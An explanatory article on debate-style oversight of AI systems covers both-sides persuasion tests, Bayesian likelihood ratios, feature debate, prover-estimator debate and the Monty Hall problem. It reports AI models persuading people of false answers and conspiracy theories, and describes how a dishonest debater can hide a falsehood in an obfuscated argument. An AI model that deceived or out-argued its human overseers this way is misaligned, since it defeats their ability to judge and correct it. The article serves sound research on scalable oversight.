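# Counterintuitive truths and both-sides persuasion tests

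## What a both-sides persuasion test is

A both-sides persuasion test is a method for judging how far to trust a persuasive argument. Two equally able advocates argue for opposite answers to the same question, and the tester treats the difference in how persuasive they are as evidence about which answer is true. "Both-sides persuasion test" is a descriptive name for a family of procedures that developed separately in psychology and in research on overseeing AI systems. Psychologists have given people arguments for both answers to reasoning problems since the 1970s, and AI researchers introduced a version called debate in 2018.

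Both-sides persuasion tests address a practical problem. Suppose an AI system tells a patient that a drug she has taken for years does nothing for people like her. She knows little pharmacology. She asks questions, the system answers them all well, and after fifteen minutes she believes it. If the system could have convinced her of this just as easily had the drug worked, her belief is no reason to think the claim is true.

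AI systems can already do something close to this. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with OpenAI's model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. On the last question of the session the model always took the side that the student had rejected, and it brought 79% of them over. The students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. (The experimenters had chosen questions on which each student felt unsure, which made the model's job easier.)

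### The procedure

The patient has heard one good case and has no idea how good a case for the opposite answer would have sounded. A both-sides test supplies the missing half. In outline:

1. Choose a question with two answers that cannot both be right.
2. Give each answer an advocate, a person or AI system whose job is to argue for it whether or not it is true.
3. Find a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI system that knows less than the advocates, and record which answer the judge favours.
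4. Let the advocates argue.
5. Record the judge's answer again, and compare how well the two cases did.

Designs differ most at the arguing stage. Judges may hear both advocates and their rebuttals of each other, as in a courtroom. Some experimenters instead give each group of judges only one side, which leaves out the rebuttals but makes it easier to measure the effect of each case on its own.

The advocates have to be equally skilled, because otherwise the test measures the difference in their skill. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that introduced debate, warned that a much stronger advocate might lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. They proposed using the same trained network on both sides and, if speaking order mattered, holding each debate twice with the order swapped. Equal skill may still not be enough. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*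 (2025) raises the objection that an advocate who sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one. Jones and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in people. In a later experiment, human advisors persuaded 43% of their listeners to accept a false answer when the advisors had earlier given that answer themselves, and 26% when they had rejected it.

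### What persuasion is worth as evidence

In terms of probability, the patient needs a likelihood ratio. This is the chance that she ends up persuaded of the surprising answer, A, if A is true, divided by the chance that she ends up persuaded of A if A is false.

P(persuaded of A | A true) / P(persuaded of A | A false)

Under Bayes' rule, a listener who has been persuaded of A should multiply her prior odds on A by the advocate's success rate when arguing for truths divided by the success rate when arguing for falsehoods. If her prior odds were 1 to 9, a 10% chance, a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. A ratio of 1 leaves them at 1 to 9 however certain she feels, since she would have felt just as certain of a falsehood. If the ratio is below 1, being persuaded should make her trust A slightly less than she did before. The update depends on the ratio, not on the advocate's overall skill.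 An advocate who persuades 95% of listeners when arguing for truths and 95% when arguing for falsehoods has a ratio of 1, while one who persuades only 10% and 2% has a ratio of 5.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander describes what amounts to an informal both-sides test, with many more than two sides, in which his ratio was 1. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who convinced him about as well as Velikovsky had. Their theories contradicted one another, so some of the convincing arguments had to be wrong. He decided that his sense of conviction was no guide to the truth in ancient history, and that he should stick with his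 prior belief, which meant siding with the professors.

Measuring the ratio takes many conversations about questions whose answers the experimenter knows. The data from Jones and colleagues allow a rough calculation. In their first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of students when its assigned answer was true and 82% when it was false, a ratio of about 0.93, which is not distinguishable from 1 in a study of this size. In the later experiment, on questions where people felt sure of themselves, the rates were 78% and 63% for GPT-5, a ratio of roughly 1.2, and 65% and 33% for human advisors, a ratio close to 2. Being persuaded by a human advisor was therefore better evidence that the answer was true, although the human advisors were less persuasive than GPT-5.

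The figure also depends on what counts as being persuaded. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI model argue for or against a conspiracy theory the listener was undecided about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference is well within chance, so truth had no advantage on that measure. But 16% of the people who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for, so the ratio is above 2 if only large changes of mind are counted.

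### Discarding arguments and choosing between them

There are two things a judge can do with the result, and they need very different assumptions.

If the case against A persuades about as well as the case for it, the cautious course is for the judge to discard both and go back to what she believed before, as Alexander did. Justifying this takes hardly any theory. One of the two answers is false, so if each case persuades 70% of its judges, an able advocate has persuaded 70% of judges of a falsehood, even if nobody knows which advocate it was.

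The bolder course is to pick whichever side persuaded better, which requires more than equally able advocates. Suppose A's case persuaded 70% of its judges and B's case persuaded 40%. Either answer could still be true. Concluding that A is right requires assuming that truth has an advantage in argument, at least on questions of this kind. Alexander calls a tool with that sort of bias an asymmetric weapon, as LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* explains. He argued that under good conditions logical debate works better for the side that is right, whereas rhetoric works equally well for anyone.

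For this second use, the relevant ratio is the chance that A's case beats its rival if A is true, divided by the chance that it does so if A is false. Suppose that true surprising answers beat the obvious alternative 30% of the time and false ones do so 10% of the time. A win then triples the odds that a surprising answer is true. A loss lowers those odds by only about a fifth, because most true surprising answers also lose, so it would be a serious mistake to treat a loss as a refutation.

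### Scoring and errors

"Persuaded better" can mean a higher conversion rate or a higher final share. The conversion rate is the share of judges starting with one answer who switch to the other after hearing the case for it. The final share is the share of all judges who hold a given answer after the arguments end.

Psychologists have often measured persuasion by counting how many people change their answers. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave students short trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each student then read another person's argument. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right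 one switched 45% of the time. No student switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

The two scores can favor different sides on the same data. Suppose 90 of 100 judges start with an obvious but wrong answer and 10 with the right one. The case for the right answer converts 36 of the 90 (40%), and the case for the wrong answer converts one of the 10 (10%). The right answer has the higher conversion rate but ends with 45 judges to the wrong answer's 55, because it started so far behind.

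Conversion rates can mislead too, because the few judges who begin on the unpopular side are rarely a random sample. Suppose 95 of 100 judges start with the right answer, and the other five believe a false theory and will never change their minds. If the theory's advocate converts a tenth of the majority, the theory wins on conversion rate by 10% to zero, although about 85 of the 100 judges still hold the right answer.

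These examples illustrate the two errors a test can make. False rejection means failing to support a true answer, and false acceptance means supporting a false one. A test that must name a winner makes both errors whenever it gets a question wrong. If the judge may decline to decide, the test can make one error without the other, and the designer can accept more of one to get fewer of the other. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman strongly favors avoiding false acceptance. He wants the judge to stay at 50-50 unless an advocate has given a fully satisfactory reason, even if the opponent argued worse. He accepts that many debates will then end without a verdict, so long as the verdicts reached are right. This seems sensible for someone about to act on an AI system's advice, but it makes the test more likely to reject true answers that are hard to prove.

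### Debate and consultancy

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The researchers suggested assigning one agent the truth and the other a falsehood only for experiments.

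The proposal rests on a single assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". On this view, a false answer has a flaw somewhere, and the opponent need only point to it. The liar must then cover the flaw with a narrower falsehood, which the opponent attacks in turn, until they disagree about something the judge can check. In one example, the judge cannot see a photograph of a cat. The honest debater points out the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass, and the honest debater replies that grass would also show green above and below. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at.

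If the assumption holds, a judge can rule on arguments too large to examine in full. Irving and colleagues made this precise by modelling the judge as an algorithm limited to polynomial time, which means its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. With perfect play on both sides, debate lets such a judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. A judge who only checks one agent's answer and supporting evidence is limited to the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether human judges come anywhere near this ideal was an empirical question. Their small experiment replaced the human with an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time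 when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for one assigned answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the consultant argues for the right answer half the time. The conversations that Jones and colleagues studied have the same form. Consultancy shows how a judge responds to a persuasive AI system without an opponent, so any improvement under debate measures what the opponent adds. The gains so far are uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that they are smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks where the debaters can quote from a text hidden from the judge. They may also depend on who is judging, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through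 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

### The worry about counterintuitive truths

A counterintuitive truth is a correct answer that most judges reject at first because another answer seems obvious. The most famous example is the answer to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. The 5-cent ball is a milder example. An unsupported claim is a surprising answer that nobody has adequate grounds to believe, though it may happen to be true. The two look much the same to a judge who hasn't seen them before, because each contradicts something that seems obvious and comes with an advocate explaining that the judge's intuition is wrong. A useful test has to support the counterintuitive truth but not the unsupported claim.

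Irving and colleagues asked whether a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes can be successfully rebutted. They also worried about good arguments that depend on concepts the judge cannot grasp. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate more generally as an amplifier. A judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone exposes it may reach answers far beyond what she could reach alone. But debate may make a judge more biased if she welcomes arguments that flatter her bias. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it. If so, the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute will hold only for some judges and some questions.

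Some counterintuitive answers are very persuasive. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs $0.05 can add that to the bat's $1.05 and get the $1.10 total. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

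The digit experiment has an example of the opposite. Most of the lying program's successes came from a few lies, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has a stroke that a 5 lacks, so the honest program needed to show the judge a blank spot where the stroke would have been. It couldn't, because the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink in them, and Irving and colleagues thought this was probably why the lie worked.

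## Why some true answers are harder to argue than false ones

Restrictive rules, like those in the digit experiment, are one of several things that can put a true answer at a disadvantage. Giving the judge more time or a better explanation removes some of these disadvantages but not others.

### Four disadvantages

The judge may have a confident wrong intuition. If a rope pulled tight around the Earth's equator is lengthened by one metre and raised evenly all the way round, most people expect a gap too small to notice. The gap is about 16 centimetres, because an extra metre of circumference adds 1/(2π) metres to the radius of any circle. A judge who gives the wrong answer a 99% chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50-50, while a judge who gives it 60% needs a ratio of 1.5. This fits a finding in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do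 Not* that judges who began with lower confidence benefited more from debate. A very confident judge may not follow the argument at all, as the columnist Marilyn vos Savant learned from readers' letters about the Monty Hall problem.

A true answer is also harder to argue when it needs many steps and the false one needs only a single doubt. Suppose an engineer argues that an old bridge can carry a heavy truck, which is true only if all 20 of its joints are sound. After hearing the evidence, the judge is 95% sure of each joint. If she treats the joints as independent, she should be only about 36% sure that the bridge can carry the truck, since 0.95 to the 20th power is about 0.36. The engineer can therefore lose the argument even if every joint is sound.

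A true answer can be harder to argue when the judge lacks the background to follow it. If a man in a boat on a small pond drops a heavy stone overboard, the water level falls. In the boat, the stone pushed aside its own weight of water. On the bottom, it pushes aside only its own volume, which is less because stone is denser than water. A judge who has never heard of Archimedes' principle has to learn it first, from an advocate she has no reason to trust. The opponent says that the level must rise because the stone now takes up room in the water, an argument anyone can follow.

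Finally, the advocate may know something without being able to give reasons for it. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano about debates between people, distinguishes between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising over data. For example, an AI system that has learned a language only from untranslated text may know what a word means because of the thousands of sentences that contain it, none of which proves much alone. In a reply to a reader, one of the two researchers wrote that debate probably works poorly for the second kind of knowledge.

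That would be a serious limitation if most of what AI systems know and people don't is of this kind. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think it probably is, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the AI system's advantage is computing power, but Lechner and colleagues argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve such a problem, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.

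### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied why some answers are harder to argue for than others, using a toy model called feature debate. A world in this model is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and both debaters can see all of them. The correct answer to the question is a quantity that depends on the features. Each debater proposes an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each. They have no incentive to lie about a feature, because the judge can check disputed features and penalise the liar. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for each possible world, updates them by Bayes' rule as features are revealed, and then estimates the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to her estimate wins.

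If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the truth wins under optimal play, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

The conjunction, "Are all K features present?", shows why. Let K be 10, and let each feature be present or absent with equal probability, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that all ten are present, so that the true answer is "yes". After the honest debater has shown m of them, the judge's probability for "yes" is

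P(yes | m shown) = (1/2)^(10 − m)

The judge's estimate that the answer is "yes" starts at 1/1024, rises to 1/16 after she sees six of the features, and reaches only 1/2 after nine. The opponent can simply reveal features irrelevant to the question, which is how a debater stays silent in the model. If the debate ends after six turns each, "no" is 1/16 away from the judge's estimate and "yes" is 15/16 away. A debater who foresees this does best to answer 1/16 instead of the true "yes". But if even one of the ten features were absent, "no" would be true, and its advocate could prove it in one turn.

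The judge in this model is a little naive because, as Kovařík and Carey acknowledge, she ignores the fact that the debaters choose what to show her. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent, who can see every feature, has not pointed to a missing one. Doing so would have won the debate at once, so the opponent's silence is strong evidence for "yes". The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the opponent is to find a missing feature if there is one.

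Kovařík and Carey also suggest modeling a judge with a confident wrong intuition as one who starts with the wrong probabilities. Suppose she thinks each feature has only a 10% chance of being present. After seeing six of the ten features, she puts the chance that all ten are present at 1 in 10,000, while an unbiased judge puts it at 1 in 16. Once both have seen all ten, they are equally certain, so the honest side can still convince the biased judge, though it takes longer.

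Time also matters when the evidence consists of independent clues instead of a chain of reasoning. Suppose each side can present one clue per turn. The true side has ten clues that each double the odds in its favour, and the false side has two that each multiply the odds in its favour by eight. All the clues together favour the true answer by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. But after three turns each, the clues the judge has seen favour the false answer by 64 to 8, or 8 to 1. The two sides are even after six turns each.

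### Debates that swing or stall

On some questions, the judge learns nothing about the answer until all the evidence is in. Kovařík and Carey give the example of asking whether the number of features present is odd. Suppose there are ten features, and each independently has a 50% chance of being present. A judge who has seen nine of them still has even odds of either answer, because the answer depends on the tenth. Unless one debater has time to reveal all ten, both do best to answer 1/2, which is always wrong, since the true answer is 0 or 1.

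The same question can make a judge swing between confident opinions. Suppose she believes that each feature has only a 1% chance of being present, when in fact all ten are. At first she is about 91% sure that the number of features present is even, since it is probably zero. When a debater reveals one feature that is present, she becomes about 92% sure that the number is odd. Revealing another makes her confident that it is even again, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey propose checking for this by reversing the speaking order. If the result changes much, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

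An opponent can also use up the honest side's time with misleading arguments that take a long time to refute. In the model, these are unlikely problems with equally unlikely solutions. When the opponent reveals a problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the solution. If she has twelve turns and ten features to show, she has time to answer two of these problems, but she loses if a single objection takes three turns to answer.

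### Obfuscated arguments

In feature debate, an opponent who knows of a flaw can point to it, but Barnes and Christiano found that real debaters often can't. They had people debate physics questions before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both debaters knew contained a mistake, though neither knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

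In a simple illustration, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows a number to be composite without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which, here and each time the range is divided further, could factor the number. The honest debater can object that one of the claims must be wrong but it's hard to say which, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection about the steps of the honest proof.

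Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through this trick, because searching for factors is obviously harder than checking a short proof. They found no such clue in the physics arguments, and they describe a general method for constructing more arguments like those. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. She then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

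An honest debater facing a long, flawed argument can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In the sound physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about one small claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect. A judge who trusts long arguments of this form will therefore accept some flawed ones, and a judge who distrusts them all will reject some sound ones.

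The honest debater may well be right if she argues instead that her opponent's case looks contrived, but she may find it hard to explain why. Her grounds may be that she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out a case for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it.

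### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for robust arguments. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with it.
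2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the current claim from the one the estimator gave earlier, the prover gains points for having named the right direction, or loses points for having named the wrong one.
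5. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine next, and the procedure repeats from step 2 with larger stakes.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a human judge decides it, and the prover scores by the difference between her verdict and the estimator's probability.

The prover gains what the estimator loses. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one of them, and therefore the main claim, is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick, the error shrinks to one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by lying.

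A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against the truth. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the argument needs all of them. The estimator insists that the main claim is false and again gives each subclaim 90%. It is completely wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so an honest prover has only small errors to point to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory for an honest prover only if it has a stable argument made of subclaims it can answer. An argument is ρ-stable if getting each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε changes the verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρ × ε. In the question about ten features, if one feature chosen at random is misjudged, each feature is wrong with probability 1/10 but the verdict is certain to be wrong. So ρ is 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims. Suppose instead the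 question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be misjudged to change the answer, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Stability protects only true answers. A dishonest prover loses on average even if its argument is unstable, and so does an honest prover whose only arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true answers will be rejected this way, because the protocol can't tell these two provers apart. They add that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on a precise combination of imprecise judgments. This seems right for legal or medical evidence but is less persuasive for mathematics, where an otherwise sound proof may fail if one line is wrong. For mathematics, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

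Barnes doubted that the protocol settles much about obfuscation. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, she praised the mathematics but pointed out that the protocol excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate. She wrote that a judge could always avoid accepting false claims by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was recognising the sound ones. Irving agreed with her broader assessment and added that the prover and estimator need similar abilities, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't handle. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable argument exists whenever the truth has enough independent evidence behind it, but nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

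A July 2026 revision of the original paper corrected an error in its main theorem by redefining stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a simpler protocol whose guarantees hold for each question, while the earlier protocol's held only on average. The second debater may now object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is correct, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

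If the first debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when most papers don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, and the opponent can find one by picking at random about a quarter of the time. If the claim is only that 50 papers support it, a single misdescribed paper is enough to reverse the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50. When an argument has several layers, the number of attempts needed multiplies. With three layers, catching a lie takes about 4³ = 64 attempts for the first, more robust argument and up to 50³ = 125,000 for the second, more fragile one. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do substantially better.

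The one attempt to train AI systems on prover-estimator debate went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) on questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, the prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the question. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the models can learn from them. They don't regard the result as a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The result is also little evidence of how stronger models would do, because these models struggled to produce relevant subclaims.

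### What more time and better explanation can fix

More time helps the bridge engineer, because if the judge can examine every joint until she is 99.9% sure of it, she can be 98% sure of the bridge. Time also helps when the evidence is spread across many weak clues. It helps much less against an opponent who can invent objections faster than anyone can answer them, because the opponent gets extra turns too.

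Explanation can supply missing background if the lesson is short and the judge can check it. A judge can learn Archimedes' principle in ten minutes and check it with a bucket. The answer about the stone then becomes demonstrable, meaning that an advocate can prove it from premises and methods she already accepts. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin counted this kind of common ground among the conditions for a demonstrable answer.

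Explanation corrects some wrong intuitions but not others. The rope puzzle can be settled with two lines of algebra that many judges already trust. But every debate ends with a judge's verdict on some small claim, and if her intuition about that claim is wrong, breaking the argument into smaller pieces won't correct it. When the verdicts are also used to train the debaters, a few such errors can lead to many wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues proved that in some cases the debaters give many times as many wrong answers as there are rounds the judge gets wrong.

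More time barely helps an advocate expose a well-hidden flaw. Ten rounds of splitting each claim in two produce about a thousand claims to check, and twenty rounds produce about a million. When an advocate's knowledge comes from patterns in data, the advocate can always make up an explanation afterwards, but it won't be the reason they believe the answer. An equally able opponent may also be able to make up an equally good explanation for the other side.

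## The Monty Hall problem

Most people at first reject the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, and some still reject it after seeing the proof. The proof takes a few lines and needs no specialist knowledge, so almost the only obstacle to accepting the answer is a confident wrong intuition.

The problem takes its name from the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant faces three closed doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats, and the car is equally likely to be behind each door. The contestant picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then follows a fixed rule:

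1. He always opens one of the two doors she didn't pick.
2. He never opens the door with the car.
3. If both of those doors hide goats, he chooses between them at random.
4. He always offers to let her switch to the other closed door.

Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3, showing a goat. She should switch to door 2, because it has a 2/3 chance of hiding the car and door 1 has only a 1/3 chance. Most people think switching makes no difference because they believe each of the two doors now has a 1/2 chance.

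### Deriving the answer

To apply Bayes' rule, ask how likely the host was to open door 3 for each place the car could be. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the other doors, so the chance is 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the chance is 1. If it is behind door 3, the chance is 0. Each location started with a probability of 1/3, so

P(car behind 2 | host opens 3) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

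Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine 300 games in which she picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 100 times. When the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 2 in 50 games and door 3 in the other 50. When the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3, and when it is behind door 3, he always opens door 2. He therefore opens door 3 in 150 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 100 of them.

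### The case for each answer

Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, argued that switching makes no difference, and put the case about as well as anyone has. His letter appears in Tierney's *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (1991), a front-page story in The New York Times. Sachs argued that once one door is shown to be a loser, there is no reason for either of the two remaining doors to be more likely, so each has a probability of 1/2.

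The best short argument for switching is that staying wins only if the first pick was right, which happens one time in three. If the first pick was wrong, the host has to open the only other door with a goat, so the car must be behind the door he leaves closed. Switching therefore wins two times in three.

Sachs wrongly assumed there was no reason to think the car was more likely to be behind one door than the other. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe this kind of reasoning as crossing out the possibilities that the evidence rules out, then scaling up the rest in proportion. This works only if the evidence was equally likely under each remaining possibility. Here, the host was twice as likely to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2 as if it was behind door 1.

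In Behavioral Scientist's *Why You Should Always Switch*, the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes a letter that applies Sachs's argument to a horse race. If one of three evenly matched horses drops dead during the race, each of the others has a one in two chance of winning. That is true of the horses, because the death was equally likely whichever of the other two was going to win.

Careful counting can also lead to 1/2. In American Scientist (2008), the columnist Brian Hayes printed an argument from a reader who accepted the host's rule. Suppose the car is behind door C. A player who first guesses A can end with A or C, and one who first guesses B can end with B or C. If the first guess is C, the host may open either A or B, and the player may then stay or switch, which gives four more outcomes. The player wins the car in four of the eight outcomes. Hayes replied that the eight are not equally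 likely, because the four that begin with a correct guess have a total probability of 1/3 and the other four have 2/3. The reader's answer is right for a player who tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, but a player who always switches wins two times in three.

### A host who opens a door at random

Now suppose the host doesn't know where the car is. He opens door 2 or door 3 at random and happens to show a goat behind door 3. In Rosenthal's *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2005), he slips on a banana peel and opens the door by accident. If the car is behind door 1, the chance that he opens door 3 and shows a goat is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, the chance is also 1/2, since he could have opened door 2 instead. If the car is behind door 3, the chance is 0, because opening that door would show the car.

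P(car behind 2 | host shows a goat behind 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 1/2

In 300 games, this host opens door 3 in 150 and finds the car there in 50. In the other 100 games where he opens door 3, the car is behind door 1 in 50 and behind door 2 in 50. Switching makes no difference, and Sachs would have been right.

In both versions, the contestant picks door 1 and the host shows her a goat behind door 3. The answer depends on what the host would have done if the car had been somewhere else. *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) gives a general formula for this, which also covers two other hosts.

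| How the host behaves after she picks door 1 | Chance of a goat behind door 3 if the car is behind 1 | Same chance if the car is behind 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat, choosing at random if he can | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always shows a goat, but opens door 2 only if he must | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shows a goat only if her first pick was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

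### Arguments that work too well

Many popular explanations for switching leave out the rule that the host must always reveal a goat. One says that the contestant's first pick had a 1/3 chance of being right, and that she learns nothing about that door when the host opens another, because he isn't allowed to open hers. The remaining 2/3 must therefore belong to the other closed door. Fallis and Lewis found versions of this argument in educational videos and in books by mathematicians and philosophers. But everything it assumes is also true of a host who picks at random between the other two doors. He is certain to reveal a goat if her first pick was right and has only an even chance of revealing one if it was wrong, so seeing a goat raises the chance that she was right from 1/3 to 1/2.

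Even people who know about the random host can make this mistake. On his web page *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, Herb Weiner counts the cases for a random host and correctly gets 50%. Further down, he explains the standard answer by arguing that the host can open doors but can't move prizes, so nothing he does can change the first door's 1/3 chance. But a random host can't move prizes either, so the same argument would wrongly give 1/3 for him. According to Priceonomics, Marilyn vos Savant, the columnist who made the problem famous, once argued that the odds on the first door can't go up to 1/2 just because the host opens a losing door, but they do if the host is random.

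The argument for switching is more persuasive with more doors. Suppose there are 100, the contestant picks door 1, and the host opens every other door except door 72, revealing 98 goats. Almost anyone would switch. *Dynamics of Strategy Adaptation in a Temporally Extended Monty Hall Dilemma* (Petrusz, Shields and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 28 students played a computer version with different numbers of doors. They switched in about 62% of games with three doors and 90% of games with ten.

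The 100-door version has the same weakness, though. Suppose the host opened his 98 doors at random and happened to miss the car. There is a 1/100 chance that the car is behind door 1, in which case he was certain to show only goats. If it is behind one of the other 99 doors, he had a 1/99 chance of missing it, and 99/100 × 1/99 is also 1/100. So the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door, although the other door looks just as suspicious as before. When vos Savant used a million doors, she did say that the host always avoids the prize, but a reader could easily be persuaded by the image and forget that condition. The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, interviewed for Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, said that people usually come round after hearing about 100 doors, but that the example doesn't quite get at the mathematical issue.

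Some arguments do use the host's rule. One is that a contestant who knew in advance that the host would show her a goat learns nothing about her own door when she sees one. This argument doesn't apply to the random host, but Fallis and Lewis point out that it still fails for a host who avoids door 2 whenever he can. The argument that switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong also fails for that host, because switching wins two-thirds of all games against him but only half of those in which he opens door 3.

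These objections concern logic and don't show how many listeners would notice the flaw. Mueser and Granberg's experiment suggests that few would. They gave 328 students written versions of the problem with different hosts. On the first question, 19% of students given the standard host chose to switch, as did 18% of those given a host who opened one of the three doors at random. The students hadn't heard any arguments, but people who pay so little attention to the host's rule would probably find the popular arguments for switching equally convincing in both versions. Researchers could test this with a changed-facts control, which presents the same argument in a case where its conclusion is false.

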